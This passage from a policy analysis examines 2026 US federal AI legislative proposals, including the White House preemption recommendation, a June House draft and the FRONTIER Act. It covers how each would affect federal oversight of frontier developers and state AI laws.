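The most serious objection is that the executive could decline to enforce a rule it cannot repeal. A ban on weaker standards would have stopped BIS from repealing the chip rule, but probably not from announcing that it would not enforce the rule, and courts seldom review such decisions.

The best remedy is to let someone other than the federal executive enforce the rule, as the Clean Air Act does by allowing private citizens to sue polluters. For AI, Congress could let state attorneys general sue, as two 2026 proposals would.

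### The White House recommendation and the June draft

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendation required by Trump's December order. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to stop states from regulating model development, while leaving them free to protect children. It also advised against creating a new AI regulator. A statute that followed these recommendations would make the December order's loosening harder to undo, because a later president could not restore the states' powers by executive order.

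In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that offered more in exchange. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would impose duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, by helping make weapons, carrying out serious crimes such as cyberattacks without human oversight, or evading control. Large developers would need audits from licensed independent organisations and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

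In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. They could still apply general laws and regulate models after release. The audit duties would also expire after three years.

The draft's duties apply only to a few companies with frontier models, but its ban on state laws applies to every model. For smaller models, the draft could remove a state rule without replacing it.

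Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the plan the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

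### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a revised bill on 23 July with Trahan and four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors. In a statement from his office, Obernolte argued that Congress had to ensure regulation "keeps pace" with AI.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to pay for yearly independent audits. The largest would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate. Since these duties would be in a statute, a president couldn't revoke them alone.

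But the bill also contains a clause that allows only loosening. After at least 180 days, Commerce could raise the thresholds that decide which models and companies the act covers, but it could never lower them. This fits badly with the bill's own instruction to take advances in efficiency into account. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would have an equally capable successor that takes 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. That model would fall outside the act, however dangerous it was, and Commerce could not lower the threshold to cover it.

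The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable only with new written findings. Companies could get a hearing. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by other means.

Under this clause, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic might have been unenforceable, although officials could have said they were acting on ordinary export-control grounds. Companies would still have little protection at first, because courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. An outage as short as that of Anthropic's two models, which were offline for 18 days, could end before a court was able to review the order.

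The FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws cover fewer subjects than the June draft's but appear to be permanent. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Those are the main subjects of the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether states could keep enforcing laws they have already passed.

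Both proposals would let state attorneys general sue over violations of the audit or assessment duties, which would help if the federal government did not enforce them. However, a state could not start a case while the US Attorney General was suing the same company over the same violation, so an administration that wanted to protect a company could sue it first and settle cheaply.

| Proposal | Effect on federal oversight | Effect on state laws |
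|---|---|---|
| White House recommendation, March 2026 | No new AI regulator | Lasting limits, with exceptions such as child protection |
| June draft | Tightens it, but the audit duties expire after three years | Bars laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Tightens it, but Commerce can only narrow its coverage | Bars new duties on catastrophic risk, with no expiry date in that section |

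### After the November elections

None of these proposals has become law. By September, the FRONTIER Act had gone no further than its referral to committee. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but didn't expect them to move quickly.

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the variety of state laws. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

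The new majority may be able to bargain for weaker limits on state laws, but it will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump has little reason to sign a bill that only tightens oversight. A compromise that trades federal duties on developers for limits on state laws has a better chance, but if the duties expired first, developers could end up with less oversight than they have now.
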